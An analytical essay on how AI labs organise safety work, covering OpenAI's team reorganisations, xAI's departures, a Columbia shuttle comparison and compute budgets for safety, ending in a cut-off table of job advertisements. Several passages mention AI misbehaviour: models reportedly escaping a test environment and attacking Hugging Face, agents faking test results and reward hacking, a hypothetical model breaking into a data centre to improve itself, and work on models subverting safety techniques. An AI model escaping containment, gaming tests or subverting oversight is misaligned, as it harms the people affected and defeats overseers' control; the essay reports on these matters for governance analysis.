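A separate team has its own head, and its members' careers don't depend on a launch. They can spend years on a problem that no current product has. But they see a model early only if its developers show it to them, and otherwise they get a finished model and a deadline. In 2024 Fortune reported that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of the original GPT-4o. A separate team can delay a release only if the lab's rules require its approval. After a failure it is easy to blame, even if the developers ignored its advice.

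Embedded safety staff, who work inside research or product teams, can follow a model through training. Before the GPT-4o update, for example, one of them might have asked how rewarding thumbs-up clicks would affect the model's honesty. If the research division runs this work, one executive is responsible for both the model's abilities and its safety. But that executive also decides what to do when the two conflict, and people outside the division may never hear about the conflict.

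If safety is everyone's job, the engineer who writes the code can spot a danger in it and fix it without asking a committee. Anyone can in principle object to a release, but in practice whoever ships the product decides. After a failure, it's hard to name anyone below the chief executive who should have prevented it.

The volunteer's dilemma, a model that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann published in 1985, explains why many witnesses can be worse than one. Suppose that $n$ employees notice the same flaw. Each would gain $b$ from seeing it fixed, reporting it costs the reporter a smaller amount $c$, and one report is enough. If they can't coordinate and all reason in the same way, the chance that nobody reports the flaw is

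$$\left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

If $c$ is a tenth of $b$, the chance that nobody reports the flaw is 1% with two witnesses, 7.7% with ten and 9.8% with a hundred. A lone witness would always report it, because $b$ exceeds $c$. Real employees talk to each other, and some are braver than others, so these numbers aren't predictions. But the model supports giving each risk a named owner. It also implies that in a large company the chance of silence is close to $c/b$, so making it easier to speak up helps more than adding witnesses.

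### OpenAI's separate teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), the company gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced the division with three teams: Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. It has also had two smaller, less technical teams.

| Team | Task | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
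| Superalignment | Aligning AI that is smarter than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models | Disputed since August 2026 |
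| Safety Systems | Deploying models safely | Under a research executive since July 2026 |

OpenAI's Superalignment team was a department built on the view that safety is a research problem. OpenAI created it to meet the four-year goal that LeCun objected to, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, one of the inventors of RLHF, led the team for the ten months it lasted.

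Daily Maverick (2024) reported that Sutskever left first, after clashing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over how fast to develop AI. Leike resigned shortly afterwards. His disagreement with management over the company's aims had reached a "breaking point", according to Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*. Leike wrote that his team had spent months "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He also complained that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

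The team was separate on the organisation chart, but it needed other people's agreement to get compute for its experiments. It probably also owed much of its influence to Sutskever's standing as a co-founder.

OpenAI moved its work on catastrophic risk into general safety research under co-founder John Schulman, who, according to The Decoder, thought AGI was possible within two or three years. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib concludes that the company had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He may be right, but OpenAI might also have still cared about the risk and decided that the work belonged in general safety research.

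Whatever the motive for the transfer, it went badly. Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of OpenAI's governance team, told Fortune that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He didn't think those who left had coordinated their departures, and described people "individually giving up".

Less than ten days after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, Morris (2024) reported that the company had a new safety committee, the board's Safety and Security Committee. Altman was an original member, but by September he had left and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair. OpenAI said that month that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Board members thus gained formal power to delay releases while many of the staff who could have advised them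 on when to use it were leaving.

OpenAI described its Mission Alignment team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, Data Phoenix reports. The team is easy to mistake for Superalignment's successor, and Gizmodo lists it as one in a timeline of OpenAI's safety departures. Joshua Achiam, who had argued in 2021 for the practices of other engineering professions, led the team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam chief futurist. He left the company in July.

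The end of OpenAI's mission alignment team reveals little about the company's technical work on alignment. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that a spokesperson called the change a routine reorganisation and said the former members were doing similar work in their new roles, but couldn't say exactly where they had gone. If a company can't say who has taken over a task, it will also have trouble identifying who is responsible when the task is done badly.

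### Safety under the head of research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff, quoted in part in Wired's *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026).

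Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" with less time between releases, which had made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. He told Zeff in a statement that safety staff should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The GPT-4o episode supports him, because OpenAI's research on related problems wasn't yet part of the release process. Pachocki's observation that progress on alignment is intertwined with progress in AI also supports embedding safety work in the research division. A lab can therefore see safety as a research problem and still merge its safety teams into research. Chen's stated reasons for the merger concern the pace of releases, which would give a lab reason to integrate the teams whether it saw safety as research or as routine engineering. The merger is thus poor evidence that OpenAI now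 sees safety as routine engineering.

Speed is also a reason to worry about the merger. Faster releases leave anyone with an objection less time to investigate it. At OpenAI, that person now works under an executive who is also responsible for research. Glaese's background in alignment may help, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI has placed safety under a research leader. The earlier change evidently didn't settle how safety and research should work together.

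Some commentators see such changes as a way to weaken safety to speed up launches. Gizmodo points out that there is no direct evidence of this in Heidecke's case. It offers a more charitable explanation, that in a young industry the stages of development that need safety checks may keep changing.

None of these teams has the formal power to delay a release. In April 2025, OpenAI told the newsletter Obsolete that it had consolidated safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee whose leader serves for one year. Under the safety framework it published that month, the group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The framework doesn't name the group's members, so outsiders can't tell how many of them also have to meet launch dates.

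These rules can work with either a separate or an embedded team. Constantin's article on Robinson's resignation in October 2026 notes that OpenAI shelved a launch that week after the model failed the company's own safety tests. So someone could still stop a release three months after the merger.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It also reported that senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that OpenAI called the change streamlining before its planned stock-market listing. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described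 the restructuring as "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget apologised for its original story and wrote that, as it understood the matter, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness.

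The two accounts are closer than they sound. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that neither side disputes that different senior staff now cover different risks. They still disagree about whether those people still form a team, and the Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report.

OpenAI told Obsolete in April 2025 that it had distributed preparedness work across several teams. If that was still true when Scandinaro arrived in early 2026, he may never have led a large team. The word "disbanded" would then exaggerate what happened in July, but the denial would also be less reassuring, because there was less of a team to preserve.

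How the work is divided matters more than the name, because some dangers involve several subjects at once. Suppose a model is good at both finding security flaws and speeding up AI research. The specialists in each area might find its score acceptable, even though a model with both abilities could break into a data centre and use the chips to improve itself. Someone has to consider the results together. According to OpenAI, that person is Jain, who also manages the rest of the company's safety work. A head of preparedness could work on such combinations full time.

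The job has had three heads in under three years, though. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI had reassigned the first, Aleksander Mądry, in 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in early 2025 to become, in his own words, "an intern" on a healthcare team. This turnover would make it difficult to hold any of the heads responsible for a failure that built up slowly.

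### Everyone's job at xAI

xAI once had both a safety team and a co-founder, Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, as Nolan (2026), in *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company*, reported. Ba left in February 2026. So did Norman Mu, who had led a safety team. Moth, in *Half of xAI's Co-Founders Are Gone. The Safety Team Went With Them*, quotes Mu's farewell message, in which he credits the team with xAI's first Risk Management Framework. That is the document with the two numerical limits, which xAI dropped in June, after the team had gone.

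Elon Musk, who runs xAI, then published a new organisation chart. Field (2026) reports in The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* that it showed no safety team. Musk answered such criticism by saying that "everyone's job is safety", a reply summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. In Moth's fuller version, Musk called a safety team a "fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX, his other companies, had no safety team, yet made the safest car and the safest rocket.

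This criticism is partly fair. Leike, who had run a prominent safety team, also complained that the team lacked the means to do its job. Abolishing a safety department changes little if it was powerless and the lab kept it only for show.

But Tesla and SpaceX don't work the way Musk suggests. Tesla employs crash-safety engineers and has its own crash-test laboratory. SpaceX has had a vice-president for build and flight reliability, a job that William Gerstenmaier, NASA's former head of human spaceflight, took over in 2021. Outsiders also check both companies. NASA had to certify SpaceX's Dragon capsule before using it for regular crew flights, and the US road-safety regulator can order Tesla to recall cars. In 2018 the regulator objected to Tesla's safety claims for its Model 3, because it doesn't rank cars within its top rating or call any of them the "safest". Perhaps Musk meant only that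 neither company has a single department called "safety", but both have specialists whose job is to find faults, and xAI's chart showed no equivalent.

Two former employees told Field how the arrangement worked at xAI. One said that "safety is a dead org" and that little review remained beyond basic filters, such as those for child sexual abuse material. He also said that people used a company-wide group chat, which included Musk, to make many decisions about what to ship. The other said that engineers put changes straight into the product, that for a long time no human reviewed them, and that Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship.

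Both spoke anonymously after leaving a company they had come to dislike, and at least one left before the February reorganisation, so their accounts may be too harsh or out of date. Musk gave a different explanation, saying some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

The public record makes the former employees more believable. Ha (2026) reports in TechCrunch's *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* that people had used xAI's model Grok to create more than a million sexualised images, including fakes of real women and of minors. A tester could have found this fault before release by asking for such an image. Much of this happened before the team's departure became public, so the new organisation chart can't have caused it. But it suggests that the team had too little power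 even while it existed, which fits Musk's description of safety departments.

The engineer Devin Kim has also sued xAI. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on safety. A court may reject the claim, but if employees believe it, the expected penalty $c$ for speaking up rises for all of them. Once $c$ exceeds the benefit $b$, nobody in the model reports anything, however many people have safety as their job.

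### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have specialist safety teams that also work on commercial models. At Anthropic, separate groups study alignment and interpretability, and another, Safeguards, works to prevent misuse. *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, describes alignment work that changed how the company trains its commercial models.

Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with its safety framework. Under the 2025 version of the framework, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, which gave outsiders two people to hold responsible. Anthropic had given the job in October 2024 to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan could learn of problems early and had the authority to act on them, but he was also responsible for the research that produces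 new models, much as Glaese is at OpenAI.

Google DeepMind divides the work between councils and researchers, who have been moving closer to production. In April 2025, the company said that its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures. That council works with the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects and has had the chief operating officer as one of its chairs. Committees can bring in people who have no stake in a particular model, but they can also make it unclear who made a decision. The Future of Life Institute has asked the company to clarify who can halt a release, which suggests that Google DeepMind has this problem.

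OpenAI's merger is therefore less unusual than the coverage implies. All three companies want their safety researchers close to the models, and they differ more in who makes the final decisions and how openly they say who does.

### The Columbia accident

NASA had to decide how close its safety staff should be to the people building and flying the space shuttle, and seven astronauts died when it got this wrong. In January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the orbiter's left wing. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth.

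The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, held that NASA's organisation and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the earlier flights for which there were pictures, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. Managers should have had to show that the strike was safe, but the engineers had to prove that it was dangerous, and they needed the missing photographs to do so.

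NASA had plenty of safety staff, but they depended for money and people on the shuttle programme, which also had a schedule to keep. Leike's team was in a similar position when it had to ask for compute. But the Board also found that the specialists who analysed the safety of the whole system were too isolated from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on design. Chen gives much the same reason for merging OpenAI's teams.

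The Board proposed separating expertise from authority. Engineers inside the programme would keep looking for hazards, but an independent technical authority would be responsible for the safety requirements, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

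By that standard, OpenAI's merger makes sense for finding problems but not for approving launches, unless someone outside research has the final say. The board's Safety and Security Committee is outside research, but it relies largely on company staff for its analysis, whereas the NASA authority was meant to do its own technical work. Combining the jobs of chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer, as Anthropic did, would also fall short, and so would making safety everyone's job, because that creates no independent authority.

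It's hard to say how well the remedy worked. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but even at the earlier rate of two shuttles lost in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 67%. NASA also changed the fuel tank and began inspecting the wings in orbit, so the safe flights are weak evidence for any one reform.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The shuttle had written requirements, including one that nothing should hit it during launch, so an independent authority could see when managers were making an exception. For alignment, as Anthropic's withdrawn goal illustrates, labs often don't know what the requirement should be, so an authority could enforce only the standards that someone has been able to write, such as a limit on a test score.

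A shuttle also had a single launch day, and the danger came mostly after it, whereas an AI model can do harm while its developers are still testing it, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. An authority that only approved releases would have acted too late to prevent that attack, so a safety authority would also need power over training and internal use.

Finally, NASA's headquarters could fund an authority that had no stake in the shuttle's schedule. In an AI lab, the chief executive who would fund such a body usually wants the model launched too. A committee of the lab's board with its own budget and technical staff would come closer to what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended, and an outside regulator would come closer still.

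## How computing power and money are divided

The Columbia investigators wanted the safety authority to have its own funding. In an AI lab, the budget that matters most is compute, and money can be less of a constraint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found in the documents for Anthropic's planned share sale that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. Its commitments to pay for compute were roughly $800 billion.

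Some safety research needs very little compute, like the half-hour training runs of Anthropic's AI agents. The cost grows with the size of the model and the amount of training. A common rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens of training text.

Testing whether good examples improve a finished model might take 30 million tokens, about the amount used in some of the *Teaching Claude Why* experiments. Testing whether the model would behave better if pre-training had left out stories about evil AIs means repeating the pre-training, on perhaps 15 trillion tokens. For a model of the same size, that takes 500,000 times as much computing power. Researchers can use a smaller model instead, but then they have to guess whether the result holds for the large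 one, and some failures, such as recognising a test, may not appear in small models at all.

Questions about where a model's goals come from tend to take a lot of compute to answer. A lab that treats safety as a research problem but gives its safety researchers only enough compute for small experiments therefore limits which questions they can answer.

### What safety research competes with

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and development (R&D) and running its models for users. It also estimates that only 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 went to the final training runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research.

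A safety experiment competes mostly with other experiments. A lab can postpone those more easily than it can interrupt a major training run, which ought to make room for the safety experiment. But every team thinks its own experiment will improve the next model, and most can point to a product that would benefit.

Products, too, can lose the competition for chips. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that OpenAI decided to wind down Sora, its video app, after employees complained that it strained the company's computing resources.

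### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which contains two versions of a promise about compute. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI wrote that it was starting a new team and dedicating 20% of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort". Further down, it described the promise as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", to be used for aligning superintelligence. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute.

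OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later. That week, Fortune reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) that the team had never received anything close to 20%, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team had an ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests.

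Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Altman and the staff forced Altman's return. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. The team depended on Sutskever to argue for its share of compute, and he never came back to work after Altman's return.

The sources were anonymous and said they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But they agreed on the main point, which fits Leike's public complaint. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

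According to Tech Brew's summary, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 reported that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Older chips are slower, so if the percentage counts chips, the team's share of the computing power was even lower. Older chips also usually have less memory, which makes it harder to run the largest models on them.

### Why the wording matters

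The promise was for a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. Many people understood it as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which has grown very fast since then.

Call the work that those chips could do in one year 100 units, and suppose that OpenAI's compute triples every year. The tripling is illustrative. On one reading, OpenAI sets aside a fifth of its 2023 chips for four years, so safety gets 20 units every year. On a stingier reading, OpenAI owes a fifth of a single year's work, spread over the four years, which is 5 units a year. If safety gets a fixed amount $a$ each year, its share in year $t$ is

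$$\frac{a}{100 \times 3^{\,t-1}}$$

| Year | Total compute | Share if safety gets 20 units a year | Share if safety gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% |

A fifth of all OpenAI's computing power would have been 800 units over the four years. The first fixed reading gives 80 units and the second gives 20, so the broadest reading of the promise is 40 times the narrowest.

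The real growth was, if anything, faster. Epoch AI found that the electrical power of OpenAI's chips tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so OpenAI's compute grew even more, from the equivalent of about 103,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, to 1.74 million. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 20,600, or 1.2% of what OpenAI had two years later. This is only a rough check, because OpenAI made the promise some months before the end of 2023, and "secured" could also include chips ordered but not yet received.

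One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team which reading was right, and described a third in which the team would get 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The New Yorker's figure is consistent only with this third reading, because the team existed only in the first year, when the other two would have given it 20% or 5%. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still technically keep the promise, but by then a fifth of its 2023 compute will be a very small part of its total. Saving most of the compute for the last year would also have been an odd way to run the project, because early experiments determine which later ones are worth doing.

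### OpenAI's later reading

In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of US senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it wasn't doing so, what the percentage was. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured in July 2023, over several years, and that it had always meant this for safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team". It said it was upholding the commitment but didn't give the percentage.

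Altman described the promise more loosely in a post on 1 August, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model*. He wrote that OpenAI would allocate "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company". Without the words "secured to date", this sounds like a fifth of all OpenAI's computing resources.

OpenAI had some basis for saying that the compute was never for one team, because in 2023 it had expected many teams to contribute. But it had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and in the same announcement it described its work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models like ChatGPT as separate. If "safety efforts" now includes that work, filters that keep ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice could count towards the 20%, and OpenAI might reach the figure without running any experiments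 on superintelligence.

Both readings are also hard to check. OpenAI hasn't published what it counted, so outsiders can't tell whether the company-wide commitment is on course. But if the promise was to a named team, its members can at least complain when it isn't kept.

### Work that belongs to two budgets

Even a lab that wanted to be open would have trouble calculating what share of its computing power and money goes to safety. When safety researchers work inside product or research teams, their experiments come out of those teams' budgets. Some training also makes a model both safer and more useful. If a lab trains a coding agent to stop faking its test results, the model becomes more honest and customers get better code, so it is hard to divide the cost of the training run between safety and product development.

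The chips that run monitoring systems for AI agents could similarly count as safety spending or as part of the cost of using the agents. In August 2026, one such system at Anthropic checked more than a billion decisions by the company's AI agents and blocked about 0.002% of them, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to draw these lines. It proposes a way for outsiders to verify whether a lab has slowed its work on more capable models. The lab would log every job its chips run, with details such as who started it and what data it used, then sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work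 is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases.

Their rule is strict for a good reason, since a lab under pressure to slow down would be tempted to relabel its ordinary research as safety. But it would count RLHF entirely as capabilities research, whereas Anthropic counted it as safety research in 2023. Suppose a lab spends 4 units of R&D compute on pure safety research, 10 on work that improves both safety and usefulness, and 86 on everything else. Its safety share is 4% under the strict rule and 14% if the mixed work also counts, and the lab could honestly report either figure.

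The share a lab reports also depends on which total it uses and what it counts. In one example by Dean and Larsen, R&D with little effect on capabilities takes 4% of a lab's compute, and capabilities R&D takes 64%. That 4% is about 6% of the R&D compute. If the lab also counts the classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse, which take another 4% of the total, it can report 8%.

A lab could also slow down for safety without any of these figures changing. Delaying a launch or pausing a training run may be a major sacrifice, but mostly of time.

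### The figures that exist

In September 2026 Anthropic published the share of its compute that goes to safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that this came a few days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic proposed three measurements to help the public follow such an effort, including how a lab divides its compute, which it called "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

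Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research and development took about 12%. These figures are Anthropic's own, and one week may not be typical, since a large training run can change every category's share. The 6% covers only R&D compute, so safety work took a smaller share of the company's total compute.

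According to IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't measure the company's total safety effort. This is a fair point, since fine-tuning takes less compute than pre-training. Even a strong team of researchers would barely affect the figure if they spent their time reading transcripts, which uses little compute.

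A small share can still be a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. If half of that went to R&D, as at OpenAI, 6% of the R&D half would be about 36,000 H100s. That is more than the roughly 20,600 that OpenAI would have set aside by reserving a fifth of its 2023 chips. Whether the share or the amount matters more depends on the research. Experiments on small models cost less as chips improve, but experiments on the newest model need more compute with each generation, so a fixed amount allows fewer of them.

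Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like this one. Until they do, outsiders have to take the 6% on trust. No comparable compute figure has turned up for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese labs, and no current count of safety staff or total for safety spending has turned up for any lab, including Anthropic. The latest numbers for OpenAI's safety staff, both from 2024, are Kokotajlo's estimate of how many AGI safety researchers remained and Kahn's figure of about 25 people on the Superalignment team when it closed.

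*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimated the safety share of labs' published research by having a language model sort posts and papers by title. The share seemed to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, but the count missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. Labs also keep secret most of their work on making language models more capable, so a count of publications can't show how they divide their effort.

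### Whether to reserve a budget

The best argument for reserving compute is that long projects rarely survive repeated competition with short ones. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a four-year goal and a quarterly budget, which would have meant 16 reviews. If a project has a 90% chance of keeping its compute at each review, and the reviews are independent, its chance of getting through all 16 is

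$$0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$$

or less than one in five. In practice the reviews aren't independent, because a powerful sponsor can protect a project through all of them. But the sponsor may leave, as Sutskever did. A product team can point to next quarter's launch, while a team studying how models generalise may have nothing to show for two years and still be doing good work.

The argument against a reserve is that it can cut safety researchers off from the rest of the lab. If they have their own chips, other teams may conclude that safety already has its share and stop putting their own resources into it. The researchers may also end up with old hardware and old models, even though, as Pachocki says, progress on alignment is closely tied to progress in AI. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took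 this to mean more testing of models in development and less theory about future ones.

A reserve can also be too large for the people meant to use it. A fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023, divided among 25 people, would have given each the equivalent of more than 800 H100s. OpenAI planned to automate alignment research, which could use almost any number of chips, but only once the automated researchers worked. A manager who saw idle chips could reasonably have lent some to another team. That might explain a team getting 10%, but hardly one getting 1% or 2% and having its requests for more refused.

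On balance, the case for a reserve seems stronger, at least for research that no product needs soon. Whether a reserve isolates its researchers depends on how the lab sets it up. The lab could promise a share of R&D compute, which grows with the company, instead of a fixed amount, and guarantee researchers access to the newest models and chips. It could also leave the cost of testing and fixing current products in the product teams' budgets, so that those teams still pay for their own safety work. Superalignment had the last of these protections on paper, and none of the others.

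Someone still has to check that the reserve goes to safety. Dean and Larsen propose that an outside auditor verify each disclosure and that the lab describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't advance capabilities. They think stronger checks could keep the error to about 6% even if a lab tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, the error could be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share. Such an audit could detect whether a lab had halved its capabilities research, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a lab that spends 6% on safety from one that spends almost nothing.

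The think tank IFP proposes to make the division conditional. Policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a lab crossed one, policymakers would give it incentives to move resources out of that research and into either spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. This avoids having to choose the right percentage years in advance, which is difficult, as OpenAI's promise shows. But a lab can't quickly produce good safety research just by moving compute to it. It also needs people who already know which experiments to run, and they need enough compute beforehand to learn that.

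## Whom the labs hire and what their researchers may publish

A lab's job advertisements show what kind of people it wants for its safety work.

Nine job advertisements that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had online between January and September 2026 give a rough picture of whom the labs want to hire. The sample is small and hand-picked (one jobs site listed 400 openings at Anthropic alone), and several advertisements have no posting date. An advertisement also shows only what a lab asks for, and the lab may hire somebody quite different.

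### Findings and launches

Two jobs at OpenAI show the contrast between research and routine process. The *Researcher, Alignment Science* will study how to train models to do what users mean and to report honestly on what they did. In one recent project, the team trained models to answer a question and then confess what was wrong with the answer, including any reward hacking. OpenAI wants "externally publishable" results from this team, as well as methods it can build into its own models.

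OpenAI posted the other job, *Program Manager, Safety*, on 13 May. The manager makes sure that nobody forgets anything before a launch by tracking the risks and fixes for each release, coordinating staff from research to legal, and creating "scalable, repeatable safety processes". OpenAI wants someone who has delivered complex projects to tight deadlines and knows content moderation. The job pays at most $240,000, while pay for the alignment researcher starts at $250,000. The gap probably reflects competition for people who can train large models more than OpenAI's opinion of launch reviews.

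Anthropic divides its work similarly. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), posted on 30 June, includes a sample project of training a language model to subvert the company's own safety techniques and seeing how well it succeeds. Anthropic wants significant engineering experience and some research experience, but no particular credentials. The maximum pay was $500,000, up from $340,000 for the same work in Anthropic's January posting, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*.

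Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* role, by contrast, fits the engineering view almost entirely. The manager gets Anthropic's misuse classifiers running for each launch and balances them against computing capacity, delays for users and false alarms. On launch day, the manager runs a "war room" and helps decide whether to go ahead. Once things are stable, the manager hands over to another team and starts on the next launch. Hiring for both jobs is consistent, because even an excellent classifier has to keep running on launch day to protect anyone.

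Google DeepMind asks for higher academic qualifications in a job on the safety of its commercial models than in one on existential risk, the reverse of what one might expect. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) advertises a job on a team that aims to reduce existential risk, where some members study how to align superhuman AI. For this job, the company asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and three years in software or machine learning. *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* (2026) advertises a job on the team responsible for the behaviour of the company's commercial models. Here the company asks for a PhD or equivalent experience and prefers people who have published at leading conferences.

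The product team needs researchers because it has unsolved problems too. In June, Google DeepMind advertised a more senior job, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026). It wrote that filters and refusal training "are not enough for agents that plan, act, and adapt", and so required applicants to have at least one scientific publication.

xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), posted on 1 June under the company's newer name, SpaceXSI, is for an engineer on Grok's image and video generator. The engineer builds moderation and detection systems while keeping "high performance and low latency". This is a sensible hire for a company whose users had made more than a million sexualised images with Grok. xAI has also looked for people to work on less visible problems. In 2025 it advertised xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Reasoning (Alignment)*, which included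 measuring and reducing deceptive behaviour, and in February 2026 it advertised xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Interpretability* (2026).

None of the nine advertisements sets a numerical target for the new employee. The person hired for OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* would help choose the milestones and develop "challenging evaluations to track progress". If OpenAI has to hire somebody to work out what progress would look like, this part of safety isn't routine engineering yet. The target is more concrete in OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, where the team collects real incidents and turns them into training data and tests.

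| Lab, job and date (2026) | Team | Duties | Background | Nearest thing to a measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Researcher, Alignment Science (online in June) | Alignment | Experiments on honesty and following users' intent | Training or testing large models | Publishable results; methods that reach products |
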